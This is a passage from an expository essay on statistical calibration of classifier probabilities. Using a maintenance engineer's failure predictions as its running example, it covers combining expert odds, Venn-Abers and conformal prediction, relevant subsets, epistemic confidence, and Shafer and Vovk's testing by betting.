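
**combined odds = first odds × second odds ÷ shared prior odds**

Here, (4/19 × 3/19) ÷ (1/19) is 12/19, so the engineer gets 39% again. Averaging the two probabilities would give her about 16%, less than the classifier's figure alone. Dawid and colleagues show that a weighted average of two experts' probabilities, with positive weights, can't be coherent under their definition unless the experts always agree. Someone who averages treats the second source as a correction to the first, when it may be further evidence in the same direction.

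Dividing by the shared prior doesn't remove shared evidence. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects to a multiplicative rule that Morris derived from axioms, because the rule doesn't let the user express how much her assessment and the expert's depend on the same things. It argues that to calibrate the expert properly, the user must specify how likely each report would be, which is the task Morris wanted to avoid.

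One model describes the dependence between two classifiers with a single number, ρ. Suppose the classifiers are equally informative and base their reports on normally distributed measurements, whose correlation is ρ among machines with the same outcome. The formula of Dawid and colleagues then implies that the engineer should add the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios and divide by 1 + ρ to get the logarithm of the combined ratio. If each classifier reports a ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 16 when ρ is 0, about 6.3 when ρ is 0.5, and 4 when ρ is 1. In her fleet, these ratios give failure probabilities of 46%, 25% and 17%. She would need past cases with both reports to estimate ρ.

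A perfect rule for combining probabilities can't recover information that the probabilities leave out. In the factory where a service protects make A and damages make B, someone who knows only the make reports 5%, and so does someone who knows only whether the machine was serviced. Given just these two reports, the engineer's probability should still be 5%. If both people told her their facts instead, she would know whether it was 1% or 9%. Dawid and colleagues say that experts would ideally share all their data, but that this is rarely possible.

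### Learning what an output is worth

The investigator in the rain example relied on her own opinion of the forecaster. An engineer with past cases can estimate the relation between reports and outcomes instead. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, do this by treating a classifier like a medical test. A doctor doesn't take a positive flu test as proof of flu, but works out the probability from results in patients whose condition is known. Their method has four steps:

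1. Train the classifier in the usual way.
2. Run it on labelled cases that played no part in training, and record each output with the true answer.
3. Estimate the joint distribution of outputs and answers, assuming only that it is fairly smooth.
4. For each new case, use this distribution to find the probability of "yes" given the output.

Platt scaling, by contrast, assumes the curve from scores to probabilities has a particular shape. The new method also estimates how much its curve might change if the engineer collected more cases.

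She can't use the training data for step 2, because the program's settings were fitted to the answers in that data. An output of 0.8 for a training case may partly reflect that case's answer, while the output for a new machine can depend only on the machine's readings. The calibration cases have to be exchangeable with the new case, and the test set that engineers normally hold back often meets this requirement.

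Dyrland and colleagues tried the method on about 18,000 molecules, of which 9% act on a particular protein. One of their classifiers was a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose output is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. An output of 0.3 corresponded to a probability of about 40% that the molecule was active, an output of 0.5 to about 75%, and an output of 1, where every tree agreed, to only 92%.

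The base-rate correction would have been badly wrong here. Dyrland and colleagues had repeated the active molecules in the training data until there were as many active as inactive ones, so the correction would have turned an output of 0.5 into about 9%. The correction assumes that the output is a good posterior for that training data, but the output here was a share of votes, which need not be a good posterior.

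They then compared decisions under different point values for right and wrong predictions. In one case, recognising an active molecule earned 10 points and missing one lost 10, while recognising an inactive molecule earned 1 and a false alarm earned 0. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best, the forest scored 0.83 when it followed the majority of its trees and 0.96 when its decisions used the learned probabilities and the point values.

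Part of this gain comes from taking the costs into account. Decisions also generally improved when Dyrland and colleagues combined the costs with the raw outputs, and sometimes they were better than with the learned probabilities. Averaged over many different sets of costs, the learned probabilities did better. They could also be used to tell when the classifier was pointless. In another case, calling a molecule active was worthwhile only if the probability was above 95%. The forest's learned probabilities never exceeded 93%, so the best policy was to call every molecule inactive without running the forest.

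### How de Finetti's theorem links belief to frequency

De Finetti's theorem also shows how a Bayesian should learn from a finite record. If she judges machines with similar scores exchangeable, she must predict as if she had spread her belief over the possible values of their unknown long-run share of failures, θ. After she sees k failures among n machines,

**probability that the next machine fails = average of θ, weighted by w(θ)**

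where w(θ) is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ times the weight that she gave to θ beforehand.

Suppose she considers only two values of θ possible, 10% and 30%, and gives them equal weight. Seven of the next 40 machines fail. This result is about 1.8 times as probable if θ is 10% as if it is 30%, so the weights become roughly 65% and 35%. Her probability that the next machine will fail is then 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 30%, or about 17%.

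As the record covers more machines, the factor that depends on it has more influence on the weights, which concentrate near the observed share. Two Bayesians who judge the machines exchangeable will therefore come to agree, as long as neither has ruled out the true share in advance. A frequentist can accept θ as a fixed, unknown frequency without putting weights on it. The Bayesian needs the weights but doesn't have to believe that θ exists, because she can use the theorem to derive it from her judgment of exchangeability.

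That judgment can be wrong. Dyrland and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to time series. If the 40 machines failed more and more often as a batch of lubricant aged, their order matters, and the engineer should give the recent failures more weight. She can't use the theorem to check whether this month's machines are exchangeable with last year's, because the theorem assumes exchangeability.

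### Seven failures among forty machines

If the engineer initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then sees 7 failures among 40 machines with similar scores, her probability that the next one will fail is 8/42, or about 19%. A frequentist reports the observed share, 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs from about 9% to 32%. The engineer is 95% sure that θ lies in almost exactly the same range, but the frequentist doesn't treat the interval as a statement of belief about θ.

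At the repair costs used so far, the difference between 17.5% and 19% doesn't affect the decision, because both numbers, and even the lower end of the interval, are far above the 2.4% at which intervention starts to pay. If a needless intervention cost $4,400 instead of $500, the threshold would be about 18%. The engineer would then intervene if she used 19% and leave the machine alone if she used 17.5%. But the choice would hardly matter so close to the threshold, because the expected costs of the two actions would differ by less than $250 at either probability.

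The difference can be more important when a group has had no failures. Suppose 30 machines with low scores all kept running. The observed share of failures is zero, so someone who uses it as the probability will never intervene on such a machine. The uniform prior gives 1/32, or 3.1%, which is just high enough to justify intervening. A prior equivalent to 20 earlier machines with one failure, which matches the fleet's 5%, gives 1/50, or 2%, which is too low. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 11%, so it includes both probabilities that justify intervening and probabilities that don't. The decision therefore depends on the prior, and she has a good reason to prefer the one based on her fleet, because the uniform prior treats a failure rate of 90% as being as likely as one of 5%, which nobody who knows the fleet would believe.

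Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, shows how a program can go wrong if it ignores sample size. If a test has come up positive only once, for a person who had the disease, simple Bayesian and frequentist estimates both put the probability of disease after a positive result at 100%. But the 95% interval for that probability runs from about 3% to 100%, however many people tested negative.

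Flater's practical example is the spam filter Bogofilter. If a word has appeared in only one past message, and that message was spam, the filter's default settings give the word a 99.2% probability of indicating spam. A uniform prior would give 2/3. The filter's own prior has less than 2% of the weight of a single occurrence. A message with the subject "urgent buy recommendation" once got through because words such as "price" and "share" had appeared once or twice in legitimate mail and never in spam. The filter gave these rare words more influence than common words for which it had much better data.

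### Averaging over a classifier's weights

A small training table also leaves a classifier's weights uncertain. The usual *plug-in* prediction uses only the best-fitting weights. A Bayesian can instead use the *posterior mean*, which averages the predictions from every plausible set of weights. For example, if two equally plausible sets of weights give a machine log-odds of −4 and −2, its probability of failure is 1.8% under one and 11.9% under the other, for an average of 6.9%. Weights halfway between them give log-odds of −3, or a probability of 4.7%. For logistic regression with roughly normal uncertainty about the weights, averaging moves every prediction towards 50% and moves the most uncertain ones furthest.

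The average is the right number for a decision because expected loss is linear in the probability. If θ is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, intervening has the same expected loss as if θ were known to be 20%. The spread matters only if the decision-maker can collect more data before deciding.

*Progression to the mean* compares the two kinds of prediction using records of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. Its logistic regressions predict death from seven variables, including age and pulse. The researchers trained them on random samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients, 500 times for each size, and tested them on the remaining patients.

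They measured the predictions by their *net benefit*, which is the number of patients who would die and whom the model selects for treatment, minus a penalty for each needless treatment. At a threshold of 2%, doctors treat anyone with at least a 2% risk of death, and each needless treatment cancels 1/49 of a correct one. In the table, zero means that a model did no better than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. Under the flat prior, all weights are equally plausible, so its plug-in prediction is ordinary logistic regression, while the Jeffreys prior mildly favours smaller weights.

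| Patients in training | Prior | Plug-in | Posterior mean | Patients the plug-in would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Flat | −0.019 | 0.022 | 520 |
| 250 | Jeffreys | 0.014 | 0.021 | 327 |
| 500 | Flat | 0.019 | 0.032 | 836 |
| 500 | Jeffreys | 0.029 | 0.031 | 563 |
| 1,000 | Flat | 0.035 | 0.038 | 1,392 |
| 1,000 | Jeffreys | 0.037 | 0.038 | 1,132 |

With 250 patients and a flat prior, the plug-in predictions were worse than treating everyone. Using the posterior mean instead helped as much as doubling the sample would have. The gains were smaller with larger samples and with the Jeffreys prior, which had already made the predictions less extreme. The posterior mean also did better with two other priors and at thresholds of 5% and 10%, though in one of the 36 comparisons the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

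The researchers also ran 4,500 simulations with artificial patients. With very few deaths per predictor, the posterior mean again did better at low thresholds but slightly worse at the highest one. In theory, a Bayesian should expect the average to do best if her prior and model are right, but not necessarily if the simulated world differs from them. Averaging also made the predicted risks about 5% too high overall in the smallest samples, probably because most risks were below 50% and averaging moved them up.

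A frequentist can adopt the posterior mean because of these test results, just as he can penalize the weights without believing in a prior. In ordinary logistic regression, the predicted risks in the training sample add up to exactly the number of deaths. He loses this property, which he may value, when he averages.

The choice of prior can matter more than the choice between plug-in and average. In the paper, the researchers estimated the risk for Sam, a 61-year-old, from a sample of 500 patients, 27 of whom died. The estimates ranged from 3.2% to 5.0% depending on the method, and a plausible treatment threshold of 4% falls within that range. Averaging raised Sam's estimated risk by 0.4 percentage points under each of the four priors. Replacing the flat prior with one that more strongly favours small weights raised the plug-in estimate by 1.2 points, enough to change the decision about treatment.

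## Can a confidence level serve as the probability for the case at hand?

Changing the prior could move Sam's estimated risk across the treatment threshold. A frequentist can avoid priors by reporting a *confidence level* instead. This is the *coverage* that a procedure guarantees in advance, the share of its uses in which its result contains the truth. A procedure that is right 90% of the time does not necessarily have a 90% probability of being right about this machine.

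### Three numbers called confidence

Software often labels a classifier's highest score "confidence". If the engineer's classifier gives 0.8 to "fails" and 0.2 to "keeps running", her screen may show 80% confidence in a failure. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a common use of this number: accepting predictions only above some threshold and rejecting the rest. But the number is still just a score. After the base-rate correction, the highest number for the same machine is 83%, for "keeps running".

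A 95% confidence level means that about 95% of the intervals a method produces contain the true value of the quantity being estimated, such as the share of failures among machines with similar scores. When 7 of 40 such machines failed, the 95% interval for that share ran from about 9% to 32%. The 95% isn't the probability that a particular machine will fail.

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers for one case, and its coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows how far sets and intervals can differ. Suppose every machine has a 50% chance of failing. With enough data, an interval for that chance can shrink to a single point. Prediction sets with 90% coverage must still list both answers for at least 80% of the machines, because any single answer is wrong half the time.

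### Keeping the answers that fit

The standard way to build such sets is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed. It compares the new case, under each possible answer, with past cases. For a confidence level of 90%, it works like this:

1. Suppose that the new machine fails, and add it to the past cases as a failure.
2. Measure how strange each case looks, including the new one.
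3. Find the share of all these cases that are at least as strange as the new one. This is the *p-value* of "fails".
4. Keep "fails" if its p-value is above 10%.
5. Repeat the steps for "keeps running".

Last month's 1,000 machines all scored 0.8 or 0.2, and a new machine scores 0.8. The engineer can measure how strange an outcome is by its distance from the machine's score, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the new machine fails, its distance is 0.2. Every machine's distance is at least that large, so the p-value of "fails" is 100%. If the new machine keeps running, its distance is 0.8. Last month 200 machines had that distance, of which 190 scored 0.8 and survived and 10 scored 0.2 and failed. With the new machine included, the p-value of "keeps running" is 201 out of 1,001, or 20%. At the 90% level she keeps answers with p-values above 10%, so she keeps both. At the 78% level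 the threshold is 22%, so she keeps only "fails".

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which makes the new machine, paired with its true outcome, equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking by strangeness. The procedure drops the true answer only if that pair is among the strangest 10%, and the chance of this is at most 10%. This argument requires no prior or base rate, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. A poor measure of strangeness makes the sets less informative but doesn't reduce their coverage.

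A Bayesian can therefore use her posterior to measure how strange a possible outcome is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that her prediction sets will have the promised coverage even if her model is wrong. Under some technical conditions, they are also the best sets with that coverage by her own standards.

Coverage depends on exchangeability, however. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) built prediction sets with a 90% coverage target for five models that predict kidney disease. Four of the five met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On a different group of patients, the coverage of all five fell to between 21% and 25%.

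### One in six

A set can contain one answer, both (in which case it is certain to be right) or neither (in which case it is certain to be wrong). Suppose that a procedure has 90% coverage, gives a single answer in 60% of cases and gives both answers in the other 40%. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 sets leave out the true answer. The 400 sets with both answers are always right, so all 100 errors are among the 600 single answers. One in six single answers is therefore wrong, although the procedure's overall error rate is one in ten.

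Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general rule:

**error rate of single answers = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single answers**

If 5% of the prediction sets were empty and 60% had one answer, the error rate of the single answers would be 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%. Earlier papers used various formulas for this rate, some of them wrong. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage can be much lower than promised among cases selected for reporting.

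The one in six is also an average over both answers, which can be wrong at very different rates. In the engineer's fleet at the 78% level, every machine gets a single answer and 80% of the answers are right, so the guarantee holds. But 190 of the 230 machines labelled "fails" keep running, so that answer is wrong 83% of the time, while "keeps running" is wrong 1.3% of the time.

Now suppose that she had used older records to repair the scores to 17.4% and 1.3%. At the same 78% level, the procedure then answers "keeps running" for every machine, and it is right 95% of the time. Both procedures keep their promise, yet they give opposite answers for her machine. If a confidence level were a probability for the single case, the machine would have at least a 78% probability of failing and at least a 78% probability of not failing. (She could demand 90% coverage among failures and healthy machines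 separately, but that guarantee is conditional on the outcome, with the drawbacks of any backward probability.)

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, give an example in which the prediction set can be empty. They predict the species of an iris with unusually long sepals from the sepal lengths of 24 other irises. The p-values are 8% for setosa and 32% for versicolor. At the 92% confidence level the set contains only versicolor, which is correct, and at 95% it contains both species. At two thirds it is empty, so they have two-thirds confidence in a prediction they know is false. They recommend reporting the highest level that leaves a single answer (92%) together with the larger p-value (32%), which they call the *credibility*. Low credibility means the case looks unusual under either answer.

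Shafer and Vovk conclude that "confidence says less than probability". Before anyone sees the data, a person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% set will contain the truth, but they may want to withdraw the offer afterwards. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, accepted this limit and applied the 95% only to the procedure. Critics thought the limit was a serious weakness. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, for example, argued that the best interval may be reasonable before the data come in but not once they are known. Mayo (1981) was a reply to him.

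### Relevant subsets

There is a general theory of when the data give someone a reason to withdraw the offer. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) uses an example, restated here with gauges. A machine's wear is an unknown whole number. Two gauges measure it, and each is equally likely to read one too low, right or one too high. The engineer reports the interval from the lower reading to the higher one. There are nine equally likely pairs of errors, and the interval misses the true wear only if both gauges read too low or both too high. Its coverage is therefore 7/9, or 78%.

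But once she sees the readings, she knows more:

| Difference between readings | Share of cases | Share of intervals that contain the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1 |

If the gauges read 3 and 5, the true number must be 4, so 78% confidence is too low. If both read 3, the interval contains only 3 and is right a third of the time.

Data that share a feature form a *relevant subset* if coverage among them is always higher than the stated level, or always lower, by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value is. Here the difference between the readings is such a feature. In conformal prediction, a prediction set that contains both answers is another, because it always includes the correct one.

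The idea appears in R. A. Fisher's writings, and Buehler (1959) connected it with betting in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*. Suppose the engineer will buy or sell, for 78 cents each, tickets that pay $1 if her interval is right. An opponent can sell tickets to her when the readings agree, gaining 44 cents per ticket on average, and buy tickets from her when they differ, gaining 22 cents per ticket every time.

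This strategy doesn't work against Bayesians whose prior is a proper probability distribution, meaning that its total weight is 1. G. K. Robinson proved in 1979 that, with such a prior, intervals with a fixed posterior probability have no relevant subsets. Even if the prior is a poor one, no feature of the data shows the stated probability to be too high, or too low, for every possible true value.

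### A price that nobody can beat

Pawitan and colleagues try to give frequentists the same protection without a subjective prior. They call a confidence level *epistemic* if it applies to the interval actually observed, and they test this with a stricter version of the betting argument. Suppose both gauges read 3 and the engineer still values a ticket on her interval at 78 cents. If she values the opposite ticket at 22 cents, her prices are coherent by de Finetti's standard, so nobody can be sure of winning a single bet against her. Buehler's opponent would profit only in the long run. But if well-informed players trade the ticket at 33 cents in a betting market, anyone can buy it there, sell it to her for 78 cents and keep the difference at once, whatever the true number is.

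To find a safe price, they begin with a summary of the data, such as an average. For each possible value of the unknown quantity, they calculate the probability of getting a summary at least as large as the observed one. This probability typically rises from 0 to 1 as the supposed value increases, and its slope is the *confidence density*. Dividing the density by the likelihood of the summary gives what they call the *implied prior*. They then bring in everything the summary left out:

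**full confidence density ∝ implied prior × likelihood of all the data**

They prove that, under certain conditions, confidence calculated from this density has no relevant subsets. In the gauge example, the implied prior gives every whole number the same weight. The full density gives 100% confidence in 4 when the readings are 3 and 5, and 33% confidence in each of 2, 3 and 4 when both readings are 3.

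A Bayesian with a flat prior would get the same numbers. But the implied prior comes from the model, not from anyone's opinion, and it may even depend on the data, which a Bayesian prior should not.

The market assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument. The theorem also covers many other priors, so it doesn't single out the implied one. Pawitan and colleagues single it out by assuming that the market's players all know the data and the model, and that their trading settles on the objective probability. A subjective Bayesian can reply that players with different priors would settle on some other price, or on none. The protection also no longer holds if the engineer has information that the model leaves out, such as the squeal of a bearing.

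They acknowledge other limits. The theorem covers only models with one unknown quantity, and the standard interval for an average when the spread is also unknown has relevant subsets. Exact results also require continuous data, whereas the engineer counts failures. There may also be several features like the difference between the gauges, and conditioning on different ones can give different confidence in the same interval. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, the author recalls Neyman saying in the 1970s that such conditioning was essentially impossible to define correctly.

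Lavine and Bjørnstad (2022), in *Comments on Confidence as Likelihood by Pawitan and Lee in Statistical Science*, dispute the earlier claim that confidence is a kind of likelihood extended to unobserved quantities, arguing that Pawitan and Lee used the wrong extended likelihood. This objection weakens the interpretation of confidence more than it weakens the theorem, whose proof doesn't rely on that claim.

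Another difficulty is that the engineer's question is about the future. Lee (2025), in *Epistemic Confidence Statement via Extended Likelihood*, separates unknowns that are already fixed from those that are still random, as the spinning needle example did. Epistemic confidence is meant for fixed unknowns, such as the wear in a machine today, but whether the machine will fail next month is still random.

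Lee also stresses that confidence is not a probability and doesn't obey Bayes' rule. He considers this an advantage in some problems. When the tracking data for two satellites get noisier, the calculated probability of a collision can fall towards zero, and he argues that confidence avoids this false reassurance. But it is a disadvantage for the engineer, who can't simply multiply her confidence odds by 3 when a mechanic's report of wear has a likelihood ratio of 3.

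*Coherent frequentism* (2009) allows an observed 95% interval to be treated as 95% certain only if 19 to 1 would be roughly fair odds given the available information. This rules out intervals that are overly cautious or leave out important information. Treating an interval as 95% certain still means ignoring any recognisable subsets that remain.

### One probability for each answer

Conformal prediction produces p-values, which an engineer can't multiply by repair costs. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, apply the same idea to probabilities. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method, it adds the new case to the past cases twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and runs isotonic regression each time. The new case then has two probabilities of "yes", p₀ and p₁. (In Vovk and Petej's original version, the classifier is also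 retrained each time.)

In the earlier table of 1,000 machines sorted by score, 28 of the 200 machines in the highest group failed. A new machine in that group gets two probabilities, 28/201 and 29/201, or 13.9% and 14.4%. In the lowest group, where ordinary isotonic regression gave a probability of zero, a new machine gets 0 and 0.5%, which at least shows that the estimate of zero is uncertain.

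Vovk and Petej prove that if the cases are independent draws from the same population, the one of the two numbers calculated with the true outcome is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that the new machine joins a group of 40, and that with its true outcome included, 8 of the 41 machines failed. Any of the 41 could equally well have been the new one, so the chance that the new one is a failure is 8/41. The engineer can't tell which number used the true outcome until the 30 days are over. This hardly matters if the two numbers are close together, but a wide gap means that she has too few comparable machines, or a classifier so flexible that it relies on only a few of them.

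The two numbers also help in judging how much Bayesians and frequentists disagree. With 7 failures among 40 similar machines, p₀ is 7/41 and p₁ is 8/41, or 17.1% and 19.5%. The frequentist's estimate of 17.5% lies between them, and so does the 19.0% of a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior. A Bayesian with a stronger prior may get an estimate outside that range. For example, the prior based on the fleet, which counts as 20 earlier machines with one failure, gives 8/60, or 13%.

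Someone who needs a single number can choose p so that its extra log loss, compared with the calibrated number, is the same whichever answer is true. That requires p₁/p = (1 − p₀)/(1 − p), which gives

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

For the 40 machines this is 8/42, the same answer the uniform prior gives. So a rule that protects against the worse of two cases can match the result of a particular prior belief without assuming any belief. Vovk and Petej merge the two numbers only to compare their method with others. Otherwise they keep them separate, because the gap between them is informative. In their tests on nine datasets with six kinds of classifier, the merged probabilities usually improved on the classifier's own.

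*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out that, unlike p-values, such probabilities combine easily with costs. At the 18% threshold considered earlier, 17.1% and 19.5% call for different actions, so she needs a rule for merging them or more records. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that more records help because the two probabilities converge as the sample grows.

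### What a guarantee for every population costs

Gupta and colleagues connect calibration, confidence intervals and prediction sets in three theorems. The first shows that approximate calibration and confidence intervals can each be derived from the other. If, for at least 90% of machines, a classifier's score is within 5 percentage points of the failure rate among machines with the same score, then the score plus or minus 5 points is a 90% confidence interval for that rate. Conversely, the midpoints of such intervals are calibrated to within half the width of the widest interval.

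The second theorem limits what anyone can know without assumptions. Suppose a method's 90% intervals are valid for every possible population. Whenever scores vary so finely that no two machines share one, those intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. For some populations, they must therefore be at least 40 percentage points wide on average, however many records the engineer collects.

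The two worlds with the same weather records help explain why. If only one machine has each score, the records look the same whether each machine had a 50% chance of failing or its outcome was already settled. An interval that is valid in both worlds has to include 50% and usually also the settled outcome, 0% or 100%.

The third theorem applies this to repair methods. Platt scaling turns different scores into different probabilities, so it has the same problem, and nobody can guarantee that it will become calibrated for every population. Sorting scores into a fixed number of bins avoids this because many machines then share a probability. With the five groups of 200 machines, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the failure rate of the highest group within about 15 percentage points of the observed 14%, at a 90% level for all five groups together. With 2,000 machines in each group, the margin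 would be about 3 points.

Platt scaling on the log-odds was still among the best methods in the practical comparisons described earlier. An engineer may reasonably prefer it if its curve fits her records, but she then relies on the curve's shape. She assumes less if she uses bins, but her machine gets the same probability as every other machine in its bin.

### A Bayesian reading of conformal prediction

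*Valid model-free spatial prediction* (2020) calls conformal prediction "somewhat mysterious" because it doesn't obviously belong to either classical or Bayesian statistics. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives it from a Bayesian argument that doesn't require specifying a prior.

Suppose the engineer has 40 past machines to calibrate her sets and wants them to miss the true outcome at most 10% of the time. Conformal prediction ranks the 40 from least to most strange and keeps any answer that makes the new machine no stranger than the 37th. The 40 values divide the whole population of machines into 41 parts. Nobody knows how large each part is, but each contains 1/41 of the population on average, whatever the population looks like. The sets miss the true outcome when the new machine falls in one of the last four parts, which happens 4/41 of the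 time on average, or 9.8%.

For losses other than a simple hit or miss, Snell and Griffiths assume the worst within each part. The expected value of their bound is

(sum of the observed losses + largest possible loss) ÷ (number of past cases + 1)

Choosing the least cautious threshold that keeps this average below the target gives the conformal rule, so the rule uses only an average. The sizes of the parts vary, and their full distribution implies a 42% probability that the last four together contain more than 10% of the population. If the engineer moves her threshold to the strangest of the 40 machines, the probability that more than 10% of the population lies beyond it falls to 1.5%, but more of her sets will contain both answers.

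The experiments show the same problem. In 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration cases each, the conformal rule kept the average loss below its target, but the expected loss exceeded the target in 20.9% of individual trials. A version that required a 95% probability of meeting the target exceeded it in only 0.11% of trials, far below the 5% allowed, so it was more cautious than necessary. In a task of labelling objects in photographs, the conformal rule exceeded the target in 43.8% of trials and the stricter version in 5.1%, and the average set grew only from 2.93 labels to 3.04 with the stricter version.

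A frequentist can accept these calculations and read the 42% as the share of calibration samples that would lead to too many errors. A Bayesian may have more doubts, because the distribution of the 41 parts describes them before anyone sees the 40 values, and Snell and Griffiths still use it afterwards. An engineer who already knew how strangeness varies across the fleet could calculate the size of each part from the observed values and would not need that distribution. Relevant subsets give reason to doubt that a probability from before the data applies to the data in hand. Snell and Griffiths's guarantee also requires the future machines to be independent draws from the same population as the past ones.

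They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut would much rather hear that this spacecraft has a 95% probability of running for ten years without a breakdown than hear that there is 95% confidence about the average life of an "imaginary population" of similar spacecraft. Their method comes closer to what the astronaut wants, because its probability depends on the calibration data the engineer actually has. But that probability is still about the error rate over all future machines, and it does not use the readings from the machine she has to decide about.

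## Can predictions be tested without assuming any true probability?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that future machines are random draws from the same population as past ones. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who helped develop conformal prediction, also developed a way to test forecasts without assuming a population or true probabilities. They treat each forecast as the price of a bet and check whether someone betting at those prices can get rich.

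### A game with three players

Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, describes a game in which a sceptic starts with $1 and tries to increase it. Each round has three steps:

1. The forecaster states a probability p for an event. This is also the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. The sceptic buys or sells tickets at that price, but only as many as he can pay for whatever happens.
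3. The outcome becomes known, and the sceptic collects his winnings or pays his losses.

The third player, Reality, is whatever produces the outcomes. Nobody has to assume that the outcomes are random. The forecaster can use any information and any method, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) gives a neural net and a physical model of the weather as examples. If the sceptic turns his dollar into a large sum, he has discredited the forecasts. He may never risk more than he has, so he can't do this by borrowing money and doubling his stake after every loss.

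Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.5, and the sceptic thinks 0.8 would be closer. In each round he spends 60% of his capital on tickets. Tickets cost 50 cents, so he gains 60% if the event happens and loses 60% if it doesn't. If eight of the ten events happen, his dollar becomes

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.87

Seven events would have left him with $1.72, and five with 11 cents. Vovk judges such results on a scale borrowed from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Multiplying the capital by more than about 3.2 counts as substantial evidence against the forecaster, by more than 10 as strong evidence, and by more than 100 as decisive evidence.

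The engineer's uncorrected score of 0.8 fails this test quickly. Suppose a sceptic starts with $1 and bets as if machines with that score had a 17.4% chance of failing. Each machine that keeps running multiplies his capital by 0.826/0.2, or 4.13, and each machine that fails multiplies it by 0.174/0.8, or 0.22. If one of the first six machines fails, he has $261 after the sixth.

### The sceptic's capital as a likelihood ratio

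The factors 1.6 and 0.4 in the first example are 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. The sceptic's final capital is therefore

**(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.87**

This is the probability that someone who says 0.8 every time gives to the outcomes, divided by the probability that the forecaster gives to them. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) shows that every bet of this kind is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and each dollar staked becomes *a* dollars if the event happens and *b* dollars if it doesn't. At the forecaster's prices, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* must equal 1. The two terms are then some rival forecaster's probabilities that the event will and won't happen, even if the sceptic had no rival in mind.

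A Bayesian can use the 6.87 to compare the two forecasters. If she gave them even odds at the start, she now gives the one who says 0.8 a probability of 87%. If she started with odds of 10 to 1 against him, she now gives him 41%.

A frequentist can use the same number as a test statistic, thanks to an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the events really do happen with the forecaster's probabilities, then for any c of 1 or more,

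**P(the sceptic's capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c**

At those probabilities every bet is fair, so the sceptic's average capital stays at $1. Suppose he stops as soon as he has c dollars. His chance of getting there is at most 1/c. If it were higher, his average capital would be more than $1, since his capital can't fall below zero in the other cases to compensate. This argument only supposes true probabilities. The sceptic can calculate his capital without them, then use the 1/c limit to judge how surprising that capital would be if the forecasts were right.

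So a sceptic who bets against correct forecasts has at most a 14.6% chance of ever reaching $6.87. An ordinary test seems to give stronger evidence, since the probability of eight or more events in ten at even odds is only 5.5%, but that figure is valid only if someone decided in advance to stop after ten events. Ville's inequality holds however long the sceptic goes on, so he can check his capital after every event and then decide whether to continue. Shafer's only condition is that the sceptic mustn't pretend he stopped earlier than he did.

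Shafer (2016), in *What does "frequentist" mean?*, explains that the significance test is a special case of betting. Testing at the 5% level is equivalent to betting $1 on an event with a stated probability of 5%, which pays $20 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Such a bet can mislead. In an example from *Testing by betting*, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of either 0 or 37, depending on the hypothesis. A result of 16.5 is just large enough to reject the mean of 0 at the 5% level, even though it is closer to 0 than to 37. A sceptic who had bet $1 according to the likelihood ratio would have only 48 cents left.

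The sceptic in the first example had to choose 0.8 before he saw any outcomes. If he has no particular number in mind, he can learn as he goes. Shafer (2008), in *What is risk?*, describes a strategy of Ville's that amounts to betting, in each round, as if the chance of the event were

(events so far + 1) ÷ (rounds so far + 2)

A sceptic can bet using the predictions of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior. Against forecasts of 50%, this strategy turns $1 into only $2.07 when eight of ten events happen, but into about $23 million when 80 of 100 do. A frequentist who would never accept that prior as a belief has little reason to object to it as a betting strategy. A badly chosen prior makes it harder for the sceptic to win, but Ville's inequality still limits how often he discredits correct forecasts.

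### Frequencies without random draws

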